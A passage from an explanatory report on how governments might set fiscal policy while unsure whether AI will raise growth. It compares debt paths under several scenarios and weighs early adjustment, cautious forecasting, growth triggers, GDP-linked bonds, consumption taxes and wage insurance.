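Several large emerging economies, including India and Brazil, now borrow mainly in their own currencies, so they avoid the heavy dollar debt that was Mexico's main problem in 1982. Many poorer countries still borrow in dollars, and Zambia, Sri Lanka and Ghana all defaulted between 2020 and 2022. Countries in this poorer group are also the most exposed to an AI boom elsewhere, which could raise the interest on their dollar debts without raising their incomes, much as the Federal Reserve's rate rises did in Latin America after 1980.

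## What can a government do while it does not know?

A government has to set taxes and spending before it knows whether or when AI will raise growth. A finance minister cannot settle the question by asking experts. David Miles of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that two recent Nobel laureates who study growth and technology disagree completely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a negligible effect on productivity, while Philippe Aghion expects it to be transformational. Budget figures will not settle it soon either, because the late and never cases look alike for ten years.

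### Acting now and waiting

The illustrative country has debt of 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2%, and interest and growth rates of 4%. AI may raise growth to 5%. If the interest rate does not change, debt after 20 years depends on both AI and the government:

| Improvement in the primary balance, starting now | AI on time | AI late | AI never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 119% | 128% | 140% |
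| 1% of GDP | 101% | 110% | 120% |
| 2% of GDP | 83% | 91% | 100% |

Improving the budget balance by 2% of GDP for 20 years lowers debt by 36 to 40 points of GDP, nearly twice as much as prompt growth from AI does. But a government that collects 40% of GDP in taxes would have to raise its tax revenue by a twentieth, or cut spending by the same amount, for that whole period.

Suppose the government wants debt to be back at 100% of GDP after 20 years. The adjustment it needs is:

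| | If it adjusts now | If it adjusts after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI on time | 1.0% of GDP | 2.0% |
| AI late | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| AI never | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Even if AI arrives on time, the country needs to improve its primary balance by 1% of GDP now. Whether it needs a further 1% depends on whether AI disappoints. Waiting lets the government find out whether growth has come, but roughly doubles the necessary adjustment in every case. If the interest rate rises by a full percentage point along with growth, the country needs as large an adjustment when AI arrives on time as when it never arrives.

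Acting too soon is also an easier mistake to correct than waiting for growth that does not come. If the government improves its balance by 2% of GDP now and AI arrives on time, debt falls to 91% after ten years. The government can then run primary deficits of 1.8% for the next decade and still end at 100%, so it can reverse almost the whole adjustment.

Waiting costs less if the government accepts debt of 140% of GDP after 20 years instead of returning it to 100%. The extra 40 percentage points of debt would raise interest rates by 0.6 points, by Swagel's rule of thumb. The country would then need to close the deficit and run a lasting primary surplus of about 0.8% of GDP, which is a moderate penalty for 20 years of lower taxes or better services.

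The possibility of a fiscal crisis could make waiting far more costly. Money used to reduce borrowing is not lost, but higher taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose the government raises taxes by 2% of GDP and this costs the economy a fifth of the amount raised. The loss would be 0.4% of GDP a year, or 8% of one year's GDP over 20 years. A crisis that left output a quarter lower for ten years, roughly as in Greece, would cost about 250%. Adjusting early would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a crisis by just over three percentage points. If the crisis cost only 10% of a year's GDP, the chance would have to fall by 80 points. Britain and the United States are more exposed to the milder kind, so the argument for adjusting by the full 2% is weaker there than in a country that cannot print the currency it borrows in.

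### The case for borrowing

Future taxpayers will probably be richer than present ones, even without a boom. *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, uses CBO's 2025 projections to estimate how rising US debt affects wages. Average real wages would grow by 50% between 2025 and 2055 if the debt ratio stayed stable, and by 45% if debt rose as projected. The rising debt would leave the average worker about $4,200 a year worse off than with stable debt, but still much better off than today. Asking a low-paid worker to give up income now so that a richer successor can have slightly more is hard to justify as fair.

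Cutting deficits at the wrong time can also shrink the economy. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Blanchard and his IMF colleague Daniel Leigh compared European growth forecasts made in 2010 with actual growth. For each extra 1% of GDP by which a government planned to tighten its budget, output was about 1% lower than forecast. If an adjustment of 2% of GDP had the same effect in the illustrative country, debt would be about 103% of GDP after one year, slightly higher than if the government had done nothing. Central banks had little room to cut interest rates in 2010. They have more now, although high inflation limits how far they could go. A government can also reduce the risk by phasing in the adjustment over several years.

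Some borrowing could bring the growth forward. Suppose the illustrative country spends an extra 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years on power lines, research and training, and as a result AI raises growth after five years instead of ten. Debt still ends at about 128% of GDP, as in the ordinary late case, but GDP is almost 5% larger. If the spending brings growth forward by less than five years, debt ends higher as a share of GDP than in the late case. No fiscal study has measured how much time such spending would save.

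The economist Tyler Cowen makes the most optimistic argument. He told an investment conference in May 2026 that if AI added just half a percentage point to productivity growth, US debt would converge to about 124% of GDP instead of heading for 200% (quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *The Future Arrives Unevenly*, 2026). Computers added about half a point to productivity growth in the late 1990s. Cowen's growth forecast is cautious. He estimates in a podcast interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, that 40% to 50% of the US economy, including government, universities and much of health care, is too inefficient to adopt AI quickly.

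Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 with the extra growth and 172% without it. Cowen quoted the 124% figure in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026). They assume that when GDP grows by 1%, tax revenue grows by 1.07%. An economy 16% larger would therefore yield about 17% more revenue, which barely changes revenue as a share of GDP. Most of the 48-point improvement must come from spending that lags behind GDP, or from interest rates that stay low. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario with a similar boost, debt was still rising at the end.

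Lustig, Kung and Paron also find that uncertainty itself benefits bondholders. An extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt, measured by the budget surpluses that back it, by 108%, while a lost point lowers it by 87%. In the debt equation, by contrast, a lost point has the larger effect. Over 20 years, it raises the illustrative country's debt ratio by 25 percentage points, while an extra point lowers the ratio by 21. The first result counts gains far into the future and assumes that governments will save them. A finance ministry that has to refinance its debt over the next 20 years should give more weight to the second result.

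The extra growth might also be temporary. The Center for American Progress points out that AI could make workers more productive as firms adopt it and then stop adding to growth. If the illustrative country grows by 5% a year for ten years and then by 4% again, its debt reaches 130% of GDP after 20 years, compared with 119% if growth stays at 5%. The debt is also rising by two points a year again.

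### Does theory favour saving or spending?

Dynan and colleagues considered what an ideal planner who cares about present and future generations would do on learning that growth was about to rise. The planner might save less, so that people alive today could share in the coming wealth. But faster growth may also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. Whether the planner saves more or less depends on how much they value equality between generations.

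Private saving complicates this further, because households that expect higher incomes, or own shares that have risen, tend to spend more, while higher interest rates encourage them to save. Even if economists could predict the net effect, they would still need to know whether the country was saving the right amount before AI arrived. Dynan and colleagues conclude that the theory offers no ready guidance on whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

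The case for acting early therefore rests more on risk than on the best estimate of growth. Miles accepted that AI might make fiscal tightening unnecessary, but asked the Lords Economic Affairs Committee whether it was right to "roll the dice for a future generation." The Cato Institute argues that hopes for AI give British politicians another excuse to put off reforming pensions and the health service, and that fixing the public finances later would be faster and harsher. The OBR estimates that a 20-year delay roughly doubles the adjustment, which supports that warning.

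Some advocates of borrowing agree that governments should not rely on AI. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to stabilise the debt soon, without cutting Medicaid or research. It estimates that this requires reducing primary deficits by an average of 2.6% of GDP, or about $840 billion in 2026. For comparison, the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) estimates that a boom on the scale of the late 1990s would eventually raise annual tax revenue by 1.8% of GDP.

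### Budgeting for less growth

A government can leave AI out of its growth forecast until the gains appear in tax receipts. Suppose the illustrative country collects 40% of GDP in revenue, spends 42% before interest, and lets spending grow by 4% a year. If AI raises growth to 5%, the primary deficit disappears in five years without any further decision. If AI comes late, the same five-year decline starts in year 11. If it never comes, the deficit stays at 2% of GDP, so cautious budgeting does not replace the initial adjustment.

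A government that counts on 5% growth from the start, and gets 4%, has a primary deficit of 4% of GDP after five years. It then has to take back money that people have come to depend on, which it would not have to do if it had underestimated growth by the same amount.

In the mid-1990s, Canada's finance ministry started from private forecasts, made them more pessimistic, and set aside a reserve of up to C$3 billion a year. If the reserve wasn't needed, it went toward reducing the debt. The federal budget moved into surplus in 1997–98 and stayed there for 11 years. Canada had also cut spending heavily, and the American boom helped its exports, so the forecasting rule was only part of the reason for the surpluses.

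The political difficulty comes in good years, when ministers and everyone who wants a tax cut or a larger budget can see that the forecast is too low. A rule that unexpected revenue must go to debt reduction helps only if parliament follows it.

### Pensions and taxes that adjust automatically

Some indexation rules save money only when growth is fast. In the OBR's projections, raising British tax thresholds with prices instead of earnings reduces the immediate adjustment needed from 3.8% of GDP to 1.1%. But this raises little extra revenue if wages stagnate, which is when the government needs it most.

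An earnings-linked pension is safer for the public finances than the triple lock. The OBR's Laura Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that linking pensions to earnings would leave British debt at about 260% of GDP in the 2070s, instead of 300% under the triple lock. Earnings indexation and Sweden's rule both work in all three cases, but if the growth never comes, pensioners bear part of the shortfall, and a government may soften the cuts, as Sweden's did.

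A growth trigger can adjust taxes in a similar way. The illustrative country could legislate today for an adjustment of 2% of GDP starting in year six, which would shrink to 1% if growth had risen by a full percentage point. Debt after 20 years would be 105% of GDP in the on-time case, 100% in the late case and 110% in the never case. The trigger cannot distinguish the late case from the never case in year six, but this does not matter because both require the full adjustment then. If the trigger instead cancelled the adjustment when growth arrived, debt in the on-time case would reach 119%, higher than the 110% in the never case.

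One weakness of triggers is that statisticians revise growth figures, as they did in Britain in 2026, so a law could raise taxes because of a number that later turns out to be wrong. A five-year average of tax revenue would be a steadier guide. Some US states already make income tax cuts conditional on revenue reaching a set level.

The second weakness is that legislators can repeal a trigger when it starts to hurt. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then repeatedly relaxed the limits.

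### Longer debt and GDP-linked bonds

Longer bonds help most in the first years of the late case and, if interest rates rise with growth, in the on-time case. In the never case they could be a mistake. If a government sells 30-year bonds worth 10% of GDP at 5.2% and market rates later fall to 4%, it pays an extra 0.12% of GDP a year until they mature. That is a fairly low price for insurance, but the US Treasury has been moving toward shorter bonds. Lustig (2026) attributes this to investors no longer paying the premium they once did for long-term Treasury bonds.

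*GDP-linked bonds* protect against weak growth directly. In the simplest design, the interest rate each year equals the growth rate of GDP plus a fixed margin. If growth drops, so does the interest bill, and if growth rises, lenders receive a share of it. With no margin, debt in the illustrative country after 20 years would be:

| Share of debt linked to GDP | AI on time | AI late | AI never | Growth falls to 3% |
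| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 119% | 128% | 140% | 165% |
| A quarter | 124% | 131% | 140% | 159% |
| All | 140% | 140% | 140% | 140% |

*Ordinary bonds pay 4% throughout. The primary deficit is 2% of GDP.*

A country with only GDP-linked bonds could no longer use faster growth to reduce its debt burden, because its interest bill would rise in step with growth, but a slump would not make its existing debt harder to bear. The bonds suit a government that fears a growth shortfall more than it values a boom. Lenders would probably charge for taking the risk and for holding an unfamiliar bond that might be hard to sell. If they charged an extra percentage point of interest on the whole debt, the debt would reach 165% of GDP even with normal growth, and the insurance would cost the government as much as the slump.

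Argentina and Greece have tried something similar. When Argentina restructured its defaulted debt in 2005, it gave creditors securities that paid out if GDP was above a set level and had grown faster than a set rate. Investors thought the securities were almost worthless. The economy then boomed, and Argentina paid roughly $10 billion over the following years. In 2014 the government introduced a new GDP series that put 2013 growth just below the threshold, and it paid nothing for that year. Investors sued, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion.

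Greece issued similar securities in its 2012 restructuring. They had paid nothing by 2025 because the Greek economy stayed far below the required level, and that year the government moved to buy them back for a tiny fraction of their face value.

Neither case tests the bonds in the table, because both countries' securities paid creditors extra in good years but did not protect the government in bad ones by reducing interest on its other debt. The Argentine dispute does show a practical obstacle, which is that the borrower's own statistics agency measures the GDP that determines the payment. Countries with independent agencies would find buyers more easily, but even honest revisions to GDP could change the payments by large amounts.

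### Taxes that reach capital income

If income shifts from wages to profits, a government can tax profits more. Dynan and colleagues cite CBO estimates that the US tax rate on a new investment that only just breaks even is about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings, so there is room to increase it. But higher rates discourage investment, and companies can move profits abroad. In the late and never cases, a tax on investment could also slow the growth the government is hoping for.

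Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. The owner of a data centre pays no consumption tax when reinvesting the profits, but pays it when spending them on a house or a holiday. The tax therefore reaches capital income without penalising investment. If household spending is 60% of GDP, a broad tax of about 3.3% on it would raise 2% of GDP.

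The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI itself. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to tax final services rather than productive investment. A tax on every use of a chatbot would fall both on people who use it for entertainment and on a laboratory that uses it to develop drugs. A value-added tax avoids burdening the laboratory because businesses can reclaim the tax they pay on their inputs.

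Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The right tax rate depends on how patient people are. Such a tax would matter only if growth were transformative, and it would not help with today's deficits.

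A consumption tax works in all three cases because it does not depend on who earns the income. It also gives a government more time to decide because, as Dynan and colleagues note, it can still reach extraordinary profits that investors have already earned, as long as they have not spent most of them. The main objection is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they would need rebates or an exemption for basic spending. The United States has no national value-added tax, and introducing one would be difficult. Foreign owners of AI companies would also spend most of their profits outside the country, where the tax would not apply.

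### Policies that would be useful in several scenarios

Dynan and colleagues think a government should consider starting some programmes on a small scale before it knows what AI will do. They point to the rise in Chinese imports after 2000, when much of the policy debate began only after laid-off workers and their towns had suffered lasting damage. If AI made a few owners of capital much richer, waiting could also give them time to gain enough political influence to block a response.

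Their first suggestion is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and, for workers aged 50 and over, covered half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Studies found that this wage insurance helped people return to work sooner without clearly reducing their later earnings. Such a programme would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations, since trade and other technologies also destroy jobs. But Congress let the old programme lapse, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim. Evidence on government training is mixed, and officials could rarely prove that AI had caused a particular job loss. Covering everyone who is laid off would avoid that problem but cost more.

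The second suggestion is a public investment fund that buys a modest amount of company shares. If profits rose sharply, the public would own part of them, and companies would find it harder to withhold returns from a shareholder than to avoid a tax. The fund would do best in the on-time case. In the late case it would have to keep its shares through years of poor returns, and in the never case it could lose money the government had borrowed. A fund worth 2% of GDP would lose 0.7% of GDP if shares fell by 35%. Politicians might also push the fund to favour particular companies, or count its profits in the budget before it had earned them.

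Dynan and colleagues also suggest laws that would start these programmes automatically, for example if unemployment stayed above a set level or capital's share of income passed a threshold. This would avoid most of the cost if AI changed little, but the triggers would depend on uncertain data that arrive slowly, and a later Congress could repeal the laws.

Policies such as wage insurance and a share fund protect people from a disruptive boom, but they don't protect the budget if growth fails to arrive. Dynan and colleagues reason that if AI has only small effects, it creates no significant new problems for fiscal policy. The government would still have its old deficit, however, and neither wage insurance nor a share fund would close it.
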